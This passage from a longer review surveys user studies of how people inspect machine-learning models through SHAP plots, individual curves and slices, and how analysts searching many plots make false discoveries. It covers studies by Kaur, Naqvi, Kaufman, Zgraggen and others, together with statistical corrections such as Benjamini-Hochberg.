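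In an exploratory analysis, participants tended to be more accurate if they were less confident in their answers (a weak correlation of −0.25 between confidence and accuracy) or thought the data contained errors (also weak, at 0.30). In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who were confident that they understood the plots read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. Because the results conflict, an inspector's confidence is a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the inspection.

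### Novices and experts

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 experts and 11 novices in data science use SHAP plots to examine a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. They sorted people into the two groups using an interview and a test of AI knowledge. Participants thought aloud while they worked, then answered ten questions.

The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. The difference is less than one question, and scores within each group varied so much that chance could easily have produced this gap. Both groups were very confident, rating their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Novices studied each plot closely, while experts tended to examine one and skim the rest.

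At first, novices often misread the more complex plots, including the dependence plots. One recalled from such a plot that men were more likely to survive, when women were. The novices' readings improved during the session, which lasted just over an hour on average, so a little practice may correct this kind of error.

Experts preferred the dependence plots, but many distrusted SHAP. Some noticed odd patterns that came from the data or the model but blamed the plotting method. Only two recognised that the plots had exposed a problem in the data or the model. When an analyst blames the plot for a fault in the model, the model can still go into use unchanged, even though the analyst noticed something odd.

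The participants were all between 21 and 30 years old, and the experts specialized in machine learning. In the published cases from medicine and engineering, people found the faults through their knowledge of the subject, but none of these experiments compares people with and without such knowledge.

In Naqvi and colleagues' first round of recruitment, most people with high test scores turned out to know much less than their scores implied, and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited through trusted networks instead. Such participants are hard to detect in an online survey without interviews.

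### Slices by themselves

All the experiments so far combined curves with other charts. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) gave some participants only individual curves. They recruited 818 people online, about three quarters of whom had at most a beginner's knowledge of machine learning.

The participants saw seven scenarios in which a model used an applicant's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to decide whether to approve a loan. The model was biased against women, approving 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women in a test set. In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six displays.

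One of the six explanations was LIME, which runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a case, fits a linear model to the results, and shows each input's weight as a bar. Two SHAP charts and a table called ELI5 also show each input's contribution. Anchors gives a rule, such as a range of ages and a type of job, under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The individual curves appeared in one plot per input, with the applicant's real value marked.

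| Display | States each input's contribution | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | yes | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | yes | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | yes | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | yes | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Individual curves | no | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | no | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Participants did badly on comprehension with individual curves, but the questions favoured displays that state each input's contribution. For every decision, participants were asked whether the model would approve the loan, which input had the most predictive power, and which inputs pushed the model towards yes or no. LIME prints the answer to the last question, which accounts for 27.8 of LIME's 41.2 points.

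An individual curve shows this answer only indirectly. In the loan example, applicant C is an employee with an income of 60 and a score of 40. The height of C's income curve is 20, 30 and 40 at incomes of 20, 40 and 60. If these incomes are equally common, the curve's average height is 30, so C's income contributes $40-30=10$ points. A bar chart would show "+10". Someone with only the curve would have to know how common each income is, use that to calculate the curve's average height, and subtract the average from C's score. If the inputs interact, this isn't enough to get SHAP's value, which also depends on slices through other base points.

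The curve would have had the advantage with a different question. If we ask what C would score with an income of 40, a reader can get the answer, 30, from the curve but not from a bar labelled "+10". Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that individual curves aren't designed to show importance, and that their study couldn't include questions that the other displays had no information about. The low score therefore shows that untrained people struggle to work out contributions from slices, but not that they would miss a wrong shape.

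The results on bias are more worrying, because slices are well suited to revealing it. One of the five plots showed the model's output for the same applicant as a man and as a woman, so a reader only had to compare two bars. Yet people with individual curves perceived the least bias of all six groups and trusted the model the most. Many of them may have compared the bars and seen nothing wrong, or may never have looked for a difference, but it's impossible to tell which from the scores.

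### Adding numbers to the curves

Kaufman and colleagues then tested whether the curves did badly because readers had to work out the contributions themselves. In their *explicitness experiment*, a new group saw the same curves, but moving the mouse over a plot now displayed the model's prediction and the input's value and contribution, such as "+0.07" for an age of 55. They compared this group with the earlier one that had seen the plain curves.

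The numbers raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. They raised perceived bias by 0.22 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. The gain in comprehension is unsurprising, since the added numbers were the answers to some of the questions. The increase in perceived bias, though small, is better evidence that the numbers helped people notice what the model was doing.

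Another of their experiments raises the possibility that slices can distract people from a model's faults. The researchers made two versions of a bar chart of contributions for the same biased model. One showed individual curves when the participant pointed at an input, and the other had neither these curves nor axes. People who saw the version with curves perceived less bias, by 0.27 standard deviations, and trusted the model slightly more, while their comprehension was almost the same. Because the axes also differed, the curves may not be the cause.

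In the comparison of the six displays, participants were poor judges of their own understanding, as in the studies of data scientists. The correlation between how well participants thought they understood the model and how well they did was only 0.33.

### Several curves or a heat map

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* includes a small online study comparing region-specific curves with two-input heat maps. Its 25 participants, who ranged from novices to experts, answered questions about how the time of day affects predicted bike rentals. They worked once with region-specific curves from a CALM and once with a model that has a main curve for the hour and heat maps for its interactions.

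Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with the region-specific curves and 34% with the main curve and heat maps, but there were only two questions. One asked how many hours must pass to lower the prediction by 50 rentals. Ten people (40%) answered it correctly with the region-specific curves, compared with three (12%) with the main curve and heat maps. On the other question, 17 people (68%) were correct with the region-specific curves and 14 (56%) with the main curve and heat maps.

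The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert account for nearly all the difference. They scored 65.4% with the region-specific curves and 30.8% with the heat maps. Given these figures, the other 12 must have given 10 correct answers out of 24 with the curves and 9 out of 24 with the heat maps. The study therefore gives no reason to expect novices to find region-specific curves easier.

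The design also favoured the curves. All participants saw the region-specific curves first and practised with them on five questions about a simpler model, getting 83.2% right. They had no such practice with the heat maps. The CALM paper acknowledges that it did not balance the order of the displays or the difficulty of the data.

The result also does not show that people read two-input slices badly. A heat map in this kind of model shows only the interaction between two inputs, so the reader has to add it to the main curve and to the other heat maps that involve the hour. A two-input slice would show the total. An ordinary individual curve would answer a question about one particular day without any addition, but the study did not include one.

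### Expert ratings of slices

Torsney-Weir and colleagues compared one-input and two-input slices more directly. Their tool, Sliceplorer, overlays many one-input slices in each plot. They compared it with HyperSlice, which shows two-input slices, and with three displays that show how a function's peaks and valleys connect. They rated each display for nine tasks, as did four visualisation experts who had examined eight datasets. Ratings ran from 0, if the task was impossible with the display, to 3, if the display fully supported it.

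*Sliceplorer evaluation results* contains two tables of ratings without labels. The accompanying description suggests that the first gives the developers' ratings and the second gives the experts' average ratings.

| Task | One-input slices, first table | HyperSlice, first table | One-input slices, second table | HyperSlice, second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the highest and lowest points | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
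| Find areas with an unusual shape | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Group areas with similar shapes | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tell one-input from two-input relationships | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

For the other five tasks, one-input slices always received a 3 in the first table and a 2 in the second, and HyperSlice never did better. Two-input slices did better only for recognising relationships between inputs, which agrees with the theory.

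These ratings are opinions about convenience, and nobody checked whether the raters found the true highest point or the unusual area. A person can easily find the top of the highest curve on the screen and still miss a narrow peak that none of the curves crosses. The one-input slices also use many base points, while HyperSlice shows only one at a time, so part of the one-input slices' advantage may come from covering more of the space.

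### What readers had in front of them

| Study | Displays | Slices alone? | Fault for readers to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues (2020), InterpretML users | Additive curves and bar charts | no | Spike at 38 and other problems |
| Kaur and colleagues (2020), SHAP users | Dependence plots and bar charts | no slices | The same |
| Kaur and colleagues (2024) | Static or interactive plots of several kinds | no | Spike at 38 and duplicated education |
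| Naqvi and colleagues | SHAP plots of several kinds | no slices | None planted |
| Kaufman and colleagues, curves group | Individual curves | yes | Bias by sex |
| CALM study | Region-specific curves, or a main curve with heat maps | no | None |
| Sliceplorer ratings | One-input or two-input slices | yes | None |

Only one group, the participants given individual curves in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, had to find a known fault using slices alone. Those participants were mostly beginners, and the researchers measured their general impression of bias instead of recording who identified the fault. We therefore have no good estimate of how often a trained inspector using only slices will catch a fault visible in them.

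The faults were also easy in that each could be seen in the plot of a single input or by comparing two such plots. None of the researchers planted a rare-region failure, which would have required readers to combine several plots or move the base point. *How Much Can We See?* (2019), which proposes a measure of how well partial dependence explains a model, notes that its authors knew of no research on how well people combine more than two partial dependence plots. The CALM study comes closest to testing this. Its participants had to combine a main curve with heat maps, and only 3 of the 25 answered the harder question correctly.

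None of the studies measured how often readers doubt a sound curve. Kaur and colleagues (2020) gave credit for any expression of doubt, so a participant who doubted everything would have received a perfect score.

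## Experiments with people: false findings when analysts search many views

A reader who sometimes sees patterns in noise will report more false patterns the more plots they look at. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. A dataset with 20 inputs gives 190 scatterplots of two inputs each. Suppose every input is pure noise and the reader sees a pattern in 5% of noise plots. The reader will report $190\times0.05=9.5$ false patterns on average. If the plots are independent, the chance of reporting none is $0.95^{190}$, or about one in 17,000.

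With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs and about 250 false patterns. Few people would look at that many plots, but an AI agent or a program that recommends charts easily could. *VizRec* (2018), a paper on such programs, warns that an unlimited search will eventually find an "interesting" chart even in random data.

Picking out the most striking plot makes the problem worse, because it selects the largest chance pattern. High-dimensional data contain more chance patterns to choose from, and an analyst who can also combine inputs has far more. For 100 cases and an outcome unrelated to any input, the table shows the strongest correlation with the outcome that an analyst would typically find, first among single inputs and then among all weighted sums of them.

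| Noise inputs | Best single input | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

If $p$ inputs are unrelated to the output, the squared correlation between the output and the best-fitting weighted sum of the inputs averages $p/(n-1)$ for $n$ cases. With 99 inputs and 100 cases, there are enough weights to fit every case exactly, so the best projection shows a perfect straight line.

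### When the curve is real

A slice of a fixed model contains no such noise. Anyone who runs the model again gets the same curve, so an inspector who finds strange ridges in ten of 190 two-input slices has found ten real features of the model. If the aim is to find a wrong output, a longer search can only help, because a wrong output is still wrong even if the inspector checked thousands of others first.

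Analysts go wrong when they generalise from a curve, for example by taking it as a fact about the world. A flexible model trained on noise learns bumps from it, and an analyst looking for the most interesting curve will tend to pick the one with the largest bump.

Another mistake is to take one slice as typical of the model. For the earlier model $x_1x_2$, with inputs between −1 and 1, the slope along $x_1$ averages zero, but the steepest of 100 slices through random base points typically has a slope of about 0.99 or −0.99. Redrawing that slice gives the same slope every time, so an analyst has to compare it with slices through other base points to see that it is unusual.

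Most experiments on false findings used plots of data, so they bear directly on the first mistake and only by analogy on the second.

### Twenty-eight students and 155 findings

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people report patterns that aren't there. Zgraggen's thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), describes the experiment in full. The researchers generated data about customers of an invented shopping site or participants in an invented sleep study. They paired the attributes at random and gave each pair a correlation of random strength. The shopping data had 12 attributes, so six of the 66 possible pairs had a real relationship.

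The 28 participants were students who had taken introductory statistics. Each received a new dataset of 300 or 1,000 records and had up to 15 minutes to explore it with bar charts and heat maps. The instructions were to report "any reliable observations" that could help the site or the sleepers.

The participants reported 155 findings. On average, 62.5% of a participant's findings were wrong. Of the 119 claims that a pattern existed, 91 were false, compared with only one of the 36 claims that there was no pattern. The *false discovery rate*, the share of claimed patterns that are false, averaged 73.8% across participants.

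A false finding can also misdirect the rest of an analysis. One participant wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep quickly sleep better, and spent the remaining time looking for what affects how quickly people fall asleep.

The researchers then reviewed a recording of each session with the participant, using eye-tracking data to establish what the participant had compared. They counted 620 comparisons that had led to no report, four for every reported finding. Even if all 775 comparisons had shown only noise, 91 false claims would be a rate of 12%, more than twice what a standard significance test allows. The number of comparisons therefore can't fully explain the false claims, and the participants were also too quick to call something a pattern.

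Zgraggen and colleagues turned every finding into a significance test and compared three ways of confirming it.

| Confirmation | Average false discovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Tests on the same data, correcting for reported findings | 11.0% |
| Tests on fresh data, correcting for reported findings | 4.6% |
| Tests on the same data, correcting for unreported comparisons too | 6.2% |

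They used the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which aims to keep the false discovery rate below a chosen level, here 5%. Given $m$ tests, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect) is at most $0.05k/m$. It then accepts the $k$ findings with the smallest p-values. Suppose a participant reports five findings after 22 unreported comparisons, and only one has a small p-value, 0.005. That finding is accepted if $m$ counts only the five reported findings, where the threshold is 0.01, but not if it counts all 27 comparisons, where the threshold is 0.0019.

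Most of the improvement came from testing the findings at all. Using fresh data then removed more than half of the remaining false discoveries, but the fresh data were ideal, generated by the same formula and in the same quantity as the original data. All three confirmation methods also rejected one participant's correct finding that women tended to sleep a little more than men.

### Rewarding people for being right

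Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, object that the students had no reason to be cautious because nobody penalised them for false findings. They also object that the students' charts did not show uncertainty. They cite an earlier study by Battle and Heer in which people answered specific questions about data and made errors at most 25% of the time.

The researchers ran their own preregistered experiment, in which participants played a manager who sees profits from only 20 of the 200 stores in each sales region. Participants looked at 12, 16 or 20 regions at once and picked those where they thought the average profit of all stores was above zero. Their pay depended on the quality of these decisions. One group saw the raw data points, another saw 50% confidence intervals, and a third saw curves of the probability distribution.

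People who saw raw points did worse than significance tests run on each region without correcting for the number of regions. Those who saw intervals or probability curves did better than the uncorrected tests, but worse than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Every group had incentives, so a lack of incentives can't fully explain why people do badly with plots of raw data. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how much the incentives helped.

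Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, describe a result by Nguyen and colleagues. Novices who saw individual records drew more cautious conclusions than those who saw only averages. The novices who saw records were less than a fifth as likely to mention an effect without its size, and they responded more to whether the sample had 50 records or 1,000. This suggests showing individual curves along with a partial dependence curve. But the spread of individual curves comes from interactions, so it isn't a margin of error.

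### Guessing where an image model fails

People who inspect a model also have to describe what they see. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such descriptions are right in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They use "slice" for a subset of the data, such as all photographs taken in snow. "Group" is a clearer word for such a subset, because nothing varies along an axis as it would in a slice of a function.

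The model had to detect objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli in photographs. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, searched for groups of similar images on which the model often failed. For comparison, the researchers also made groups of randomly chosen failures. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of up to 20 images and described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on.

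To check a description, the researchers looked for other images that matched it. They counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object. They found enough matching images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those 136 (51%) were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 35% for random failures, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random failures was statistically significant.

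A description that fitted the images well was no more likely to be right. Of the descriptions of the algorithms' groups that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of those groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms cause this by selecting images with errors. Suppose a model detects 70% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow. In 100 snowy photographs with one stop sign each, it misses 30 signs. If an algorithm groups 16 of these misses with four successes, a viewer will see 20 snowy scenes with an 80% failure rate and conclude that snow causes the failures.

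Viewers also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each group. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and all three differed from one another for 30%.

The same selection effect can mislead someone who inspects slices of a function. Suppose the lender searches thousands of individual income curves and collects the 20 that fall most steeply. All 20 belong to self-employed applicants, but if most of these people also happen to have high debts, the lender may attribute the steep falls to debt. That explanation would be wrong even though the curves are exact, because debt doesn't change the effect of income in the loan model. The experiment didn't measure how often people would make this mistake with curves, since its participants looked only at photographs.

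### Hiding the real plot among decoys

The *lineup protocol*, which Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009, tests whether a pattern stands out from noise. An analyst generates decoy plots from a *null model*, in which the relationship of interest doesn't exist, and hides the real plot among them. Someone who hasn't seen the data then picks the plot that looks most different. With 19 decoys, a viewer would pick the real plot by chance one time in 20, the usual 5% threshold.

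*Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) reports that Majumder and colleagues later validated the protocol with human viewers, who sometimes did better than conventional tests. Choosing the null model is the difficult part. For example, neighbouring places tend to have similar values, so viewers can easily spot a real map among maps with shuffled values, even if the real map shows nothing of interest.

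A lineup also doesn't correct for an earlier search. With 20 noise inputs and 100 cases, the strongest of the 190 correlations is typically about 0.29, while the strongest among 19 noise plots is typically about 0.21. If an analyst searches all pairs and puts the strongest in a lineup, it will therefore often stand out from the decoys even though it is only noise. To make the comparison fair, each decoy should be the strongest plot from its own set of 190 noise plots.

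An analyst could make decoys for a model's curve by shuffling the outcomes, retraining the model and drawing the curve again. Herbinger and colleagues' test of heterogeneity uses the same idea, but compares a computed number instead of asking a person to judge the plots. A lineup of the real curve among decoys can show whether a bend reflects more than noise in the training data, but not whether the model is fit for use. The asthma curve in the pneumonia model could have passed a lineup, because its pattern was not noise.

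### Stating expectations before looking

Koonchanok and colleagues tested whether people make fewer false discoveries if they first say what they expect. They showed each of 80 online participants 16 scatterplots on questions such as how a film's running time relates to its box office sales. Most plots had only nine points, and six of the 16 were misleading samples. Before seeing each plot, half the participants drew the trend they expected and indicated how sure they were.

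These participants identified the true relationship 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Their false discovery rate was 47.2%, compared with 53.5% for the others. The improvement was modest and no greater for misleading samples than for sound ones. Both groups did much worse when the true answer was "no relationship".

The design favoured prior beliefs, because the researchers set the true relationships to match the average expectations of 40 other people. The experiment therefore shows that consulting common beliefs helps when those beliefs are right. An inspector may instead have an accurate curve and a wrong expectation. Stating a belief may also have made people reluctant to give it up. Participants who had stated one were less willing to trust the large samples, and one dismissed a large sample that contradicted the prediction as "wrong in some sense". This evidence is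 limited, because each participant saw only two large samples.

A second experiment with 120 people tested two ways to counter this tendency: highlighting points that contradicted the prediction, and showing how uncertain the sample's trend was. Neither reliably improved accuracy.

### Keeping count during the search

The *Bonferroni correction* is a simple way to account for many tests. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so for 190 pairs, each p-value must be below 0.00026. With 100 cases, a correlation then has to exceed about 0.36, instead of 0.20 for a single test. For the 4,950 pairs among 100 inputs, the threshold rises to 0.43. The correction keeps out noise, but it also excludes many real, moderate relationships.

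It is also hard to know how many tests to count. *VizRec* points out that standard corrections assume a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data, while an analyst exploring data chooses each plot in response to the last. The correction must therefore cover every test the analyst might have made, and *VizRec* limits the number of possible charts to keep this manageable. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comparisons between plots from comparisons within a single plot, since one plot can contain many patterns.

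*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) takes a sequential approach, in which the analyst has a budget of permitted error and decides how much of it to use on each test. Zgraggen's thesis includes a prototype with a gauge that shows the remaining budget. But the software has to identify what the analyst is testing, and someone looking at two bar charts may be comparing their averages, shapes or spread. Zgraggen trained a simple program to infer the type of claim from what participants said aloud, and it was right 68% of the time. Koonchanok and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet shown whether such methods work for human analysts.

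### Is every glance a significance test?

Hullman and Gelman argue that exploring and testing are hard to separate, and that the multiple comparisons view describes only part of what analysts do. That view fits what the statistician John Tukey called "rough confirmatory analysis", when someone has noticed a pattern and asks how far to believe it. But people also plot data to find errors, learn what is typical or get ideas. Hullman and Gelman propose treating each plot as a *model check*, a comparison between the data and what the analyst expected. The expectation can be much more detailed than "no relationship", and they want software to help analysts make it explicit.

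This describes the published cases of model inspection well. Readers who knew about asthma would have found even a flat asthma curve suspicious, but a test for "no effect" would not have flagged it.

How far to trust a finding depends on how common real relationships are among the pairs of variables plotted, not only on the number of plots. Suppose a reader sees a pattern in 5% of noise plots and in 80% of plots with a real relationship. If one pair in ten is real, 190 plots yield about 15 true findings and 8.6 false ones, so 36% are false. With only 20 plots, the share is still 36%. If one pair in 100 is real, the share rises to 86%. The analyst's prior knowledge of the subject can therefore matter more than an exact count of the plots viewed.

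The number of patterns examined still matters when someone picks the best one and claims that it holds beyond the data. Participants in the study by Zgraggen and colleagues were making such claims, because they were asked for reliable observations. Hullman and Gelman cite Tukey's question of how many things an analyst might have looked at, and they accept that people sometimes draw conclusions from plots alone when they should have done further analysis. They disagree with the multiple comparisons researchers mainly about which theory should guide the design of tools, and less about whether false findings are a problem.

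### Checking a claim on new cases

Analysts on either side of this debate can test a finding on data they didn't use in the search, which *VizRec* calls the simplest and safest method. For claims about the world, this is often expensive because someone has to collect new outcomes. Setting aside part of the existing data is cheaper but leaves fewer cases for both the search and the test.

Claims about a model are much easier to check, because the model will return an output for any new case, even if nobody knows the actual outcome. The inspector who blamed high debts for the falling income curves could draw 60 new applicants with high debts and plot their curves. The employees' curves would all rise, which would refute the explanation. If the inspector had instead claimed that income lowers the score of self-employed applicants, all the new curves for such applicants would fall. If 60 random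 cases contain no exceptions, the rule of three puts the rate of exceptions below about 5%, with 95% confidence. An inspector who revises the claim after seeing these cases needs another batch to test the new version.

New cases from the same source can't correct a bias they share with the old ones. In the pneumonia data, for example, asthma looked protective because patients with asthma received intensive care.
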